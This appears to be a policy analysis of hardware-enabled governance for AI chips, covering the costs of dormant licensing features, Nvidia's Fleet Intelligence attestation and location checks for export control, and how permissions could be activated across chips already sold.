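| Build in and leave off | Added cost on every chip, plus any lost sales | Activation | Does not reach chips sold earlier |
| Firmware only | Very little | Writing and distributing an update | Weak against an owner who attacks the chip |
| Wait and replace | None | A new design, then new chips | Years of delay |

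Firmware is by far the cheapest option. Ansari cites an estimate that a location check based on signal delays would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years, including several dozen reference servers. Even ten times that amount would be far less than the cost of any change to the silicon. A government that expects to deal mainly with cooperative companies may need nothing beyond firmware.

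Building governance features into the chip is worth the money only where firmware is not enough, for example to resist owners with laboratories or to make measurements that existing counters cannot. Waiting costs nothing if the need never arises. If it does, development starts only once the need is clear, and CNAS estimates that it takes 18 months to four years.

A government could take a cheaper course between building the feature in and waiting, by paying for the design and testing without requiring anyone to put the circuits into chips. This would remove most of the development time and risk no sales. Petrie and colleagues argue for starting research and development early, which supports this option at least as well as it supports selling chips with the feature inside. New chips with the feature would still need time to replace old ones.

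### The break-even rule

Let *C* be the total added cost of building the feature in, *p* the probability that someone will need it, and *S* the cost that having it would avoid. Building in is worthwhile if

*C < p × S*.

Dividing *C* by *S* gives the break-even probability, above which building in pays.

Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last between three and six years, so *p* has to be the probability that the need arises while these chips are in use. A treaty ten years from now would not justify a feature in a chip sold today. The feature also has to work when someone activates it. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of working, because owners refuse the update or have disabled a fuse, the expected saving halves and the break-even probability doubles. *S* should also be discounted, because the manufacturer spends *C* now and any saving comes later. At 8 per cent a year, a saving five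 years away is worth about two-thirds of its face value.

A chipmaker would pay *C*, while most of *S* would go to governments and to owners who did not have to replace their hardware. The rule can therefore favour building the features in even when no chipmaker would do so without a mandate or a subsidy.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer sells five million chips at $30,000 each and that the feature adds $50 to the cost of each chip. The $50 covers the $32 for area and leaves $18 for the other items discussed above, which is not enough for all of them. The feature would add $250 million in total, while replacing all the chips later would cost $150 billion. Building the feature in would therefore save money on average if the probability of needing it were above 0.17 per cent, or about one in 600.

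If the feature drives away 1 per cent of sales, the manufacturer loses $1.5 billion in revenue, six times the cost of the hardware, and the break-even probability rises to about 1.2 per cent. The manufacturer's actual loss would be smaller than the lost revenue, because it would not have to make the unsold chips. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for Nvidia in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At that margin, the lost profit is about $1.1 billion.

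The $150 billion cost of replacing every chip is probably the wrong figure for *S*. *S* should be the cost of the cheapest alternative that would meet the need, which is rarely full replacement. Owners who cooperate could install a firmware licence. Inspectors could watch chips in known data centres and have the operator cut the power if necessary. A government might then replace only the chips that neither method could cover. If those were a tenth of the total, the cost avoided would fall to $15 billion.

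| Sales lost because of the feature | Added cost | Break-even if all chips would need replacing | Break-even if a tenth would |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 billion | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| 1%, counted as gross profit | $1.37 billion | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1%, counted as revenue | $1.75 billion | 1.2% | 12% |
| 5%, counted as revenue | $7.75 billion | 5.2% | 52% |

If the alternative were to replace all the chips, someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a treaty will need the feature would build it in under the assumptions in the first three rows. If the alternative were to replace only a tenth of the chips, they would build it in only if doing so lost no sales. Doubling the hardware cost from $50 to $100 would matter much less than changing the share of chips replaced or the sales lost.

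The example is somewhat out of date in both price and volume. Epoch AI estimates prices of about $25,000 for an H100, $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell chip in a GB200 system, and $38,000 to $49,000 for one in the newer GB300. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter was $107.6 billion, according to Observer. Epoch AI estimates that computing, as opposed to networking, has made up 80 to 85 per cent of data-centre revenue in recent years. Dividing the computing revenue by $43,000 a chip gives about two million chips a quarter, or eight million a year. This figure is rough because nearly $20 billion of the revenue came from the new Rubin generation, which may have quite different prices.

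With eight million chips at $43,000 each, the governance hardware would cost $400 million, a 1 per cent loss of sales would cost $3.4 billion, and replacing all the chips would cost $344 billion. The break-even probabilities hardly change, at 0.12 per cent without lost sales and 1.1 per cent with them, because costs and savings rise together.

Nvidia's largest customers could easily cause a 1 per cent loss. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter. Moving less than 2 per cent of those purchases elsewhere would be enough to cause the loss, and Google and Microsoft already have AI chips of their own. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 800,000 of Google's TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

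According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, demand still exceeds supply. During a shortage, a manufacturer that loses a customer may be able to sell the same chips to the next one in the queue and lose nothing. Losing customers would start to reduce its sales once supply caught up. A manufacturer deciding now about a chip that will go on sale in two years has to guess whether the shortage will be over by then.

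Full replacement could also cost more than the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chip prices exclude servers, clusters and buildings, some of which an owner might have to change along with the chips. The old chips may also have useful life left. Observer reports that customers renewing long rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. At two million chips a quarter, replacing five million would take all of Nvidia's output for more than seven months.

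### How quickly new chips displace old ones

A government that waits can require the feature in new chips and let the old ones become a smaller share of installed computing power, without having to replace them. How long this takes depends on how fast the installed total grows.

Suppose installed compute doubles every *D* months, nobody retires any chips, and every new chip has the feature from month zero. If the stock at the start is 1, then after *t* months it is 2<sup>*t/D*</sup>, and the original 1 is the only part without the feature. The covered share is therefore

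*coverage = 1 − 2<sup>−t/D</sup>*.

With *D* = 10, this gives about 56 per cent after 12 months and 81 per cent after 24. The ten-month figure comes from an older Epoch AI estimate that computing power from Nvidia chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. More recent estimates show faster growth, but they do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI has estimated that total compute across the major chip designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or doubled every seven months. In its October 2026 update, it found that new computing capacity has been doubling every nine months since 2024.

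The formula needs a figure for the installed stock of chips, but the nine-month figure describes the chips sold in each quarter. If quarterly sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. The stock grew faster than that after sales surged in 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that new capacity grew roughly sixfold a year. Nine months is therefore a better guess than seven for the next few years.

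| Doubling time of installed compute | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 56% | 81% | 92% |
| 9 months | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 7 months | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 24 months (a sharp slowdown) | 29% | 50% | 65% |

Fast growth weakens the case for building features in early, because a government that starts late can catch up quickly. At a nine-month doubling time, it would reach 80 per cent coverage about 21 months after the first equipped chips went on sale. CNAS's estimate for development is 18 months to four years, which brings the total wait to roughly three and a quarter to five and three-quarter years. If growth slowed sharply, the chips already sold would remain important for much longer, and building the feature in early would be worth more.

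For someone who would otherwise wait, building the feature in early saves this delay, not the price of new chips. Suppose a feature already present in 80 per cent of compute would save 39 months, the shorter of those waits, and the chance of needing it is 5 per cent. To justify an added cost of $1.75 billion, a government would have to value each month saved at about $900 million. That may seem a lot for better export enforcement and very little for preventing a catastrophe, and this calculation can't determine which purpose the feature would serve.

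The formula assumes that no chips are retired and that every new chip has the feature. The first assumption understates coverage, because old chips are retired first, but Epoch AI expects retirement to have little effect on the total. The second overstates coverage and is much less realistic. If only a share *s* of new compute has the feature, coverage is *s* times the figure in the table. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of total compute at over 60 per cent. If Nvidia alone adopted the feature and kept a 60 per cent share of new compute, coverage would reach about 51 per cent after two years at a nine-month doubling time and could never exceed 60 per cent.

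Even when a high percentage of computing power is covered, the uncovered amount can also be large. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and those chips will still exist when newer ones outnumber them. The training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations described earlier needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, so the 2025 stock could in principle support some 600 of these runs at once. Coverage of 84 per cent would be very useful for a rule about the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of the newest chips, but much less useful for a rule about runs that a few tens of thousands of older chips could handle.

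### What became of hardware sold with locked functions

Chip and computer companies have often sold hardware containing functions that the customer has not paid for, because designing a separate version has a fixed cost. A company that wants to offer two versions of a chip can design and test two, or make one and switch part of it off. Using illustrative figures again, if a second design would cost $200 million and the unused circuits cost $32 a chip, the single design is cheaper until more than six million buyers receive circuits they do not use. A chipmaker facing a licensing rule in only some countries might therefore prefer to put the feature in every chip and leave it off elsewhere.

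Intel has sold server processors with features built in but switched off. Under Intel On Demand, customers could pay to unlock functions in its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips, such as circuits for compression, encryption and data analysis. They could also pay more upfront for a fully unlocked chip, according to Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Thomas-Krenn's *Intel On Demand*, a server seller's guide, describes both one-time activation and a pay-for-use version for cloud companies. According to the guide, one of the functions, QuickAssist, had previously come only in particular processors, so the scheme let Intel lock the function in one product instead of selling separate ones. Intel told customers that they could turn part of the purchase price into a running cost.

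The programme did not last. Intel archived its public software project in November 2025, and its newer Xeon 6 processors do not have the feature. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* attributes this to customers, including cloud companies, refusing to pay for functions already in the chips they had bought. That is plausible, but Intel gave little public explanation and may have had other reasons. An earlier attempt, the Intel Upgrade Service of 2010, sold unlocks for a cheap desktop processor and was also unpopular.

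This history weakens a comparison that supporters of licensing have used. Ansari summarised RAND's offline licensing scheme in April 2026 and repeated its description of Intel On Demand as commercially viable, although Intel had archived the project five months earlier. Intel showed that a large manufacturer can ship locked functions in ordinary server chips and unlock them in the field, but not that customers will pay to unlock them.

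IBM's capacity on demand has lasted much longer. IBM sells mainframes and large servers with spare processors and memory, which customers activate permanently or temporarily when their workload grows. The spare parts provide more of what customers already use, and activating them avoids the disruption of installing new hardware. Intel's customers, by contrast, were paying for specialised functions that many of them may not have needed.

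A dormant licence check is harder to fund than either product, because no customer would pay to activate it. Its cost has to come out of the chipmaker's margin, higher prices for everyone or public money. But customers will already have paid for most of a governance feature if it can share circuits with hardware they want for their own reasons. Petrie and colleagues point out that demand for protecting AI models and data has already led chipmakers to add encryption and some verification, and that Amazon has been working on network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers.

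## How Nvidia's attestation hardware came to be used for export checks

Nvidia's attestation hardware is an example of governance hardware that customers had already paid for. Nvidia built it into its accelerators so that cloud customers could protect their data. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company made the same hardware part of a system for checking where exported chips are, without changing the chips.

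### Hardware for customers who distrust their cloud provider

Confidential computing lets people run a program on someone else's machine without the machine's operator being able to read the program or its data. A hospital might use it to train a model on patient records in a rented data centre. The hospital would first want proof that it was using a real GPU in the protected mode, since the operator could otherwise run software that imitated one and collect the records. *Confidential Compute Attestation*, a guide from the cloud company io.net, explains how customers can check that a rented Nvidia H200 is genuine and that its confidential-computing functions are on.

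An export inspector has much the same problem as the hospital. In both cases, the operator might cheat and controls all the ordinary software on the server. Nvidia had already designed the GPU so that this software could not access its signing key. The main thing missing was location, because a signature can prove which chip made it but not where the chip was.

### From optional tool to requirement

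In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software for its GPUs. TRT World reported that the company had been demonstrating it privately and expected to support the Blackwell generation first. Members of Congress were proposing mandatory location checks at the time, notably in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia had opposed a requirement for tracking hardware, as Tom's Hardware noted, but its software would do much the same job.

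In a blog post that month, Nvidia itself presented the product as a dashboard that would help data-centre operators spot power surges, overheating and failing parts. The software was optional, and customers would install it themselves. The finished service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. In a technical post, Nvidia again described it as a way to keep large fleets running efficiently, and offered it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. Neither post mentioned smuggling or export controls.

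The service had been optional, but by early November 2026 cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all non-US neoclouds, the specialist AI cloud companies, to use Fleet Intelligence. Its statement, reported in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, presents the service as a way for customers to confirm which products they hold, and where, when BIS audits them. Nvidia did not name the companies affected, but Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, suggests that they could include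 the Dutch company Nebius and Australia's IREN, which had tried the service before its general release. Shares in both companies rose by about 9 per cent after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected a heavy burden.

Nvidia can impose the rule because it controls the supply of new chips. A neocloud that refuses can keep running its existing GPUs but may find it hard to buy more, which is a serious threat during a shortage. The threat means little to a buyer who does not plan to come back, such as the smuggler behind the Malaysian shell company. Nvidia also has less leverage where it is not selling chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that BIS measures in November led the company to stop shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

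### What the software collects and what the chip signs

Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a small program that runs on each server. According to Nvidia's documentation, the agent's readings include power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation and errors. The agent uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and under 1 per cent of the server's processor time. It can send its readings to a remote service or write them to local files.

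The agent is read-only, so it cannot change a GPU's settings, slow it down or switch it off, and Nvidia has said that no remote party can disable its GPUs, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. These limits come more from the present service than from the hardware. Nvidia holds the key that signs its GPUs' firmware, so a later firmware release could in principle add a licence check like the one in Petrie's 2024 scheme.

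Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can see what it collects. An operator could also modify the agent to report false temperatures or hide idle machines, which makes these readings weak evidence in an audit.

Attestation is much harder to fake. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a key certified by Nvidia's root of trust, and the agent forwards them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Nvidia compares them with reference values it generated when it built the firmware, and Fleet Intelligence receives a pass or a fail. An operator who edits the agent can block the measurements but cannot forge a pass.

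Tom's Hardware reports that US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme involved dummy server shells and false paperwork. Attestation could have helped here, because a shell might fool an inspector walking past a rack but has no key to sign with.

Older chips lack this protection. Fleet Intelligence monitors the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The limit on Hopper is odd, because io.net's customers can already verify the H200, a Hopper chip, for confidential computing. Fleet Intelligence does not support the older Ampere generation. Investigators at the non-profit C4ADS traced A100, H100 and AD102-series chips along smuggling routes in South-East Asia, and Fleet Intelligence could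 not attest any of them.

The system also does not reveal unenrolled chips. The dashboard shows only servers on which someone has installed and registered the agent, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. If an operator bought 10,000 GPUs and diverted 500 before enrolling the rest, the dashboard would show 9,500 healthy GPUs, and an auditor would notice the gap only by comparing that number with sales records.

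Chips that disappear after enrolment are easier to notice. Tom's Hardware has reported that companies removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, and a daily check would show when each chip stopped responding. But the check couldn't distinguish a stolen GPU from a broken one. If 1 per cent of a 20,000-GPU fleet were under repair at any time, 200 GPUs would not be responding on an ordinary day. At the $43,000 a chip used earlier, an auditor would have to find or explain $8.6 million worth of hardware.

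Auditors would also have to trust Nvidia. Intel has its own service that checks Nvidia's GPUs, and customers can run part of it locally, but the reference values and the status of the GPU's certificates still come from Nvidia. That may be acceptable for an American agency auditing an American company's exports, but it would be harder to accept under a treaty whose members did not all trust the United States.

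### Estimating location from network delay

Nvidia's location check uses the time that messages take to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the request, the greatest possible distance to the chip in kilometres is therefore

*d = 100 × (t − p)*,

where *p* is the shortest time, in milliseconds, in which the chip could have prepared its reply. Suppose a server in Singapore receives an answer after 8 milliseconds, and *p* is 2. The chip must be within 600 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

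The method gives only a maximum distance to the chip. Roundabout cable routes and busy networks add delay, so a slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, and an honest operator with a poor connection could fail the check. But an operator in Shenzhen could not pass a check run from Singapore, because nothing can make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows.

How well this works depends on the distance to the nearest prohibited place. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, plus *p*, to rule out the chip being in China. If the time the chip took to sign its answer varied by several milliseconds, the check would fail to confirm that many chips in Hanoi were outside China. Wccftech reported that Nvidia's software would show the country in which a chip was operating. Jacobs wrote that the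 software could pinpoint each GPU, which delay alone could not do.

The server also has to time the GPU's signed answer itself. If it measured the delay to the host computer and collected the GPU's signature separately, an operator could keep the host in Malaysia and have it pass the signature requests to GPUs in China. The host would answer quickly and the signature would be valid, so the GPUs would wrongly appear to be in Malaysia. Nvidia has not published enough to show whether the server times the signed answer.

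Audits may not use network delay at all. Nvidia's technical post of May 2026 does not mention it and refers instead to "compute zones", which are groups of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If these zones are only labels that the customer supplies at enrolment, an audit based on them would rely on the customer's own claim about where the chips are.

A correct location would not show who was using the chip. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of an operator who rents a server to an authorised customer and later gives someone else access. The server does not move, so the location check returns the same result. The US Commerce Department has tried to address this with separate rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. Nvidia has also reportedly told cloud providers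 to keep at least 51 per cent of their computing services with customers outside China. Fleet Intelligence can show how hard a GPU is working, but Nvidia's description of it includes nothing that would identify the user.

### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia has not said how many GPUs fall under the new rule, so outsiders cannot calculate the proportion covered.

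Rough comparisons suggest that the 100,000 covered GPUs are a small proportion of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s by the end of 2025. If each covered GPU were worth 2.5 H100s, an assumption for illustration, the 100,000 would make up about 2 per cent of that stock, which has grown since. At the rate calculated earlier, two million chips a quarter, Nvidia sells another 100,000 in less than five days. It also runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its DGX Cloud service.

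The rule of 30 November applies to a smaller group. If non-US neoclouds owned a tenth of Nvidia's 2025 stock, again an illustrative figure, the covered GPUs would equal about a fifth of what they owned. The true share is probably lower, because some of the covered GPUs are likely to belong to American companies. Lambda, one of the service's early users, is American.

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, may have bought as many GPUs as Fleet Intelligence covers worldwide. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to the company. At $40,000 for a GPU and its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 GPUs. The United States and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion to China, and the company denies any wrongdoing.

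### What Nvidia has not disclosed

Several details that would determine whether the rule works are still missing:

- Nvidia has not given a date by which neoclouds must install the software.
- It has not described any enforcement procedure or penalty for those that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.
- It has not explained how anyone will establish a chip's location during a BIS audit.
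- When the South-East Asian requirement became known, it had not said whether existing Cloud Partners would have to enrol to keep their status.
- It is unclear whether the November rule covers GPUs that a neocloud already owns or only those it buys later.

Sources also differ on who does the checking. TechRadar writes that the system will let Nvidia verify its hardware, whereas Nvidia says its customers do the verifying. This matters if a customer is the suspect. Tom's Hardware reported before the November announcement that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user of the software. If that remains true, an operator could install the software, as required by the rule, and still decide what Nvidia sees until an auditor arrives. Nvidia plans to continue physical checks at customers' sites, which would be harder to avoid.

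### How far the precedent reaches

The case shows that a manufacturer can repurpose hardware after sale through software and contracts. Nvidia announced the rule less than a year after it confirmed the location software, a shorter time than even CNAS's lowest estimate for developing new secure hardware. Nvidia could move that quickly only because it had already put device keys into its chips for other reasons. This supports the earlier suggestion that device keys should be the first of the parts to build early.

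Nvidia sold attestation as a working function that customers could use from the first day, so it is not an example of a dormant governance feature. The November rule moves part of the decision from the chip's owner to Nvidia, but Nvidia is imposing the rule as a supplier, and someone at the neocloud still has to install the agent and keep it connected.

This is fairly encouraging for a scheme that only needs to verify things. The cryptographic part works on chips customers already own, and cooperative operators have a commercial reason to run the software. A designer could improve on Nvidia's version by extending attestation to Hopper and publishing the location method. Neither change would necessarily require new silicon.

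Fleet Intelligence provides almost no evidence that a dormant licensing feature would work, because it restricts nothing and has never faced an owner determined to stop it. A neocloud could remove the agent and its GPUs would run just as fast. Nvidia might notice that the GPUs had stopped reporting, but to respond it would have to send an inspector or refuse the next order.

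## Switching the feature on across chips already sold

Activating a dormant licensing feature changes how a chip works after its owner has bought and installed it, and perhaps come to rely on it. Nvidia never had to do this with Fleet Intelligence, which only observes. Signing and checking an activation command is routine engineering, but getting the command into a chip against its owner's wishes is much harder. Every technical remedy for this makes the feature less dormant from the day of sale.

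### From decision to confirmation

As far as is publicly known, nobody has activated a dormant governance feature on an AI accelerator. The procedure below combines Petrie's 2024 licensing scheme with the flexHEG update process. Suppose a regulator wants to activate metering on two chip models for a year.

1. The regulator publishes its decision, so that owners and courts can compare the command with it. (Its legal power to decide is a separate matter.)
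2. The key holders sign a short command that names the chip models, the feature, the start and end dates, and a sequence number one higher than the last.
3. The manufacturer's update servers pass the command to owners, who load it onto their chips. Nobody has to trust the servers, because any alteration would invalidate the signature.
4. Each chip checks the signature, the model name and the sequence number, which must be higher than that of any command it has already accepted.
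5. The chip saves the new number in memory that the owner cannot rewind, then changes state. Depending on the design, it burns a fuse, loads firmware, accepts a key or replaces a permission.
6. The chip attests to its new state, and the regulator marks it off against the manufacturer's list of chips sold.

The sequence number matters most when a regulator activates the feature a second time. An owner could save the signed command that ended the first activation and try to reuse it to end the second. Its signature would still be valid, so only the sequence number would show that the command was old.

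A counter can also block valid commands if it is set too high. The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, describes a "fast-forward" attack, in which someone raises the version number so far that every later update looks out of date. A regulator could accidentally do the same by typing 1,000,000 instead of 10. A chip could reject any command that raises the counter by more than, say, 20, but a chip that had spent years in storage might then need to receive the missed commands in order.

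If the feature arrives as new firmware, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* recommends raising the chip's minimum firmware version when that firmware is first installed and using attestation to confirm it. In a small trial, it may be better to wait a few days before raising the minimum, so that operators can go back if the new firmware is faulty. The same delay would be a loophole in a general roll-out, because operators could use it to return to firmware without the feature.

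### The command that never arrives

The third step depends on the owner. Petrie notes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and not connected to the internet. Knowing the location is of limited help, because an owner can filter the data centre's connection or ignore the regulator's email.

Software engineers have long had a version of this problem. In what The Update Framework calls an "indefinite freeze" attack, an attacker keeps sending a computer the same old files so that it never detects newer ones. According to an older version of the specification, an attacker who controls the connection can always block an update, and the framework guarantees only that the failure will be noticed. That is enough when the user is the victim, because a warned user can look for another connection. But the owner of an AI chip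 may be the one blocking the update, and a warning would only confirm to the owner that the block was working.

The chip therefore has to react to silence by itself, as it does when a permission expires.

Without expiry, the regulator has to find each owner and then persuade them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78 per cent) to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

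Even when the regulator has a complete list, a chip that fails to confirm its new state might be broken, lost or hidden. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG report, calls this the "missing chips problem". A government could claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret data centre. The authorities could respond by refusing to renew the licences, as with the smuggled chips in the Malaysian case.

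### What each remedy takes away from dormancy

| Remedy | Does it reach an unwilling owner? | What the buyer gives up before activation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permission | Yes, when the permission runs out | Independence from the authoriser |
| Mandatory firmware updates | Yes, when the current version runs out | Independence, and the choice of what code the chip runs |
| Always-on location check | Yes, from the day of sale | Dormancy altogether |
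| Conditions on support, new software or resale | Only if the owner needs them | Nothing technical |

With an expiring permission, the buyer loses only independence, but that is a serious loss for a buyer who fears a future government, because the authoriser can stop the chip by not renewing the permission.

Mandatory updates demand more of the buyer than renewed permissions, which leave the firmware unchanged. At the three-month interval that Petrie and colleagues suggest, the buyer has to accept new code four times a year, and any release could change what the chip does. In *International Security Applications*, each update specifies how long it lasts. The first releases might last only a month, so that the makers can fix bugs quickly, and later ones could last longer. A buyer who wants the chip's governance features to stay dormant would therefore have to accept new code most often when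 the chip is new.

Petrie and colleagues would let the authorities shorten the interval when necessary. But that change arrives in an update, which an owner can ignore until the current update expires. If a regulator cut the interval from 90 days to seven in a crisis, the change could take 90 days to reach the last chip. The interval set before a crisis therefore limits how fast the authorities can respond to one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development on demand. Ninety days is a long delay for that purpose, and cutting the power to known data centres would be quicker.

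Another option is to sell chips with the feature already on. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require always-on location checks, so that a new chip works only if it can securely attest to its location. Nobody then has to activate the check later, and buyers at least know what they are buying.

Commercial pressure leaves the chip fully independent. *Near-Term Enforcement* suggests making the update a condition of the warranty, or of keeping a favourable status for future purchases under US export rules. A manufacturer could also withhold new software, or refuse to register a used chip to its buyer until the chip attested that the feature was on. Like Nvidia's rule for neoclouds, these measures work only on owners who still need something from the seller. They become less effective as chips age, because warranties end and owners who run the same model for years need little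 new software.

Restricting access to advanced models could put stronger pressure on owners to activate the feature. *International Security Applications* suggests that flexHEG chips used for research could share advanced models only with chips that can attest to recent firmware. An owner who blocked activation would keep the hardware but lose access to those models. This works only if the models never leave the protected system in readable form, and it would not affect an owner who trains their own models.

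A seller can also avoid the problem by starting with strict rules and only loosening them. Owners would install each update willingly, because it would let them do more. *International Security Applications* describes how this approach could be used after a major AI incident, with new chips at first allowed to run only approved work. This is the opposite of selling chips with the features switched off, and few buyers would choose such restricted chips while unrestricted ones were still on sale.

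### One million chips with 90-day permissions

Suppose a million chips have permissions that last 90 days, with expiry dates spread evenly. On day 0 the regulator stops issuing unrestricted permissions and offers only new ones that carry a metering rule. If a permission lasts *L* days, the share of chips that must have accepted the new rule or stopped by day *t* is

*share = t ÷ L*, up to a maximum of 1.

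About 11,000 permissions expire each day. A third of the chips must switch to the new rule by day 30, two-thirds by day 60 and all by day 90.

If another million chips had no expiring permissions and the owners of 70 per cent agreed to switch the feature on within a month, 700,000 chips would have switched by day 30, more than twice as many as expiry alone would force by then. The other 300,000 might never switch, and they would be enough for nine simultaneous training runs of the 32,000-chip size described earlier. With expiring permissions and the same cooperation, 80 per cent would have switched by day 30 and all of them by day 90, so expiry matters mainly for owners who would otherwise refuse.

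Even with expiry, the chips can do a lot of work before the deadline. The average chip has 45 days left on day 0, so the million chips could do 45 million chip-days of work under the old terms. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so the chips could complete about 15 such runs.

The authoriser should also spread the expiry dates within each owner's fleet. An owner who renewed 32,000 chips together just before the decision would have almost the full 90 days needed for one of these runs. If the same chips expired evenly over the period, they could do only half the work.

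The interval also affects honest owners. The table shows the effect for one million chips if nobody renews early or holds spare permissions.

| Length of permission | Chips that must switch by day 30 | Last chip switches by | Renewals per day | Chips stopped if renewals fail for five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | All | Day 7 | 143,000 | 714,000 |
| 30 days | All | Day 30 | 33,000 | 167,000 |
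| 90 days | 333,000 | Day 90 | 11,000 | 56,000 |
| 365 days | 82,000 | Day 365 | 2,700 | 14,000 |

If permissions last 90 days, the regulator could prevent most of these stoppages by letting owners renew two weeks early. If the new permission started when the old one ended, an owner could hold up to 104 days of permission, so the last chip might switch two weeks later.

Spare permissions cause a much longer delay. If every chip held one unused 90-day permission, no chip would have to switch before day 90, and the last could wait until day 180. *Near-Term Enforcement* suggests requiring attested proof that an owner has used its old permissions before regulators issue more.

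The chip could measure the 90 days in clock cycles, about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> at 1.5 GHz, or by the calendar. If the permission counts cycles, an owner who runs a chip half the time can make it last 180 days, or keep a reserve of chips switched off for a crisis. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a possible remedy. A calendar-based permission avoids the problem but needs a secure clock that keeps running without mains power. It would also expire on honest owners' spare chips stored in a warehouse.

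*International Security Applications* warns that one state could secretly delay an update until its rivals had installed theirs, and for a while it alone could break the new rules. To deal with this, the command could include a start date of day 91. Chips would receive the rule at different times over the 90 days, but it would take effect on all of them together.

### Attestation first, licensing last

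A regulator with time to spare should activate attestation first, then metering, then licensing. If attestation fails, it doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and it shows which chips the regulator can reach. The regulator might require, say, 95 per cent of known chips to respond correctly before activating metering.

Metering can then run for a while without any limits. The regulator should be able to find faulty meters by comparing their totals with other records. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their electricity and that consumption roughly indicates computing activity. If a building's power use doubles while its chips record no extra work, the regulator should inspect it. At the start of the licensing stage, chips could keep running and only record when they would have stopped, so that the regulator could find mistakes before they did any harm.

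If each permission lasts 90 days, three stages in sequence would take 270 days. That gives honest owners time to prepare and hostile ones time to stockpile licences or tamper with their chips. In an emergency, the regulator would have to skip the early stages and accept more errors.

Each stage should begin with a pilot group, which would also test whether the dormant feature still works. The group has to be fairly large to show that wrongful lockouts are rare. If 1,000 chips go through the change without one, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 per million chips. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 100 per million would take a pilot of about 30,000 chips with no wrongful lockouts.

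These figures hold only if chips fail independently and the pilot resembles the whole fleet. A firmware fault might affect every server of one make and none of the others, so the pilot should include each chip model, the main server makes and at least one isolated site. Most owners in the pilot will be volunteers, so it can reveal faults but is a poor test of evasion.

### Isolated data centres

Expiring permissions can still work in data centres that are kept offline for security reasons. *Near-Term Enforcement* proposes that the owner collect the chips' device IDs, send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal, and load the signed licences sent back. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes renewing licences through a connection or by physical delivery, with inspections where necessary.

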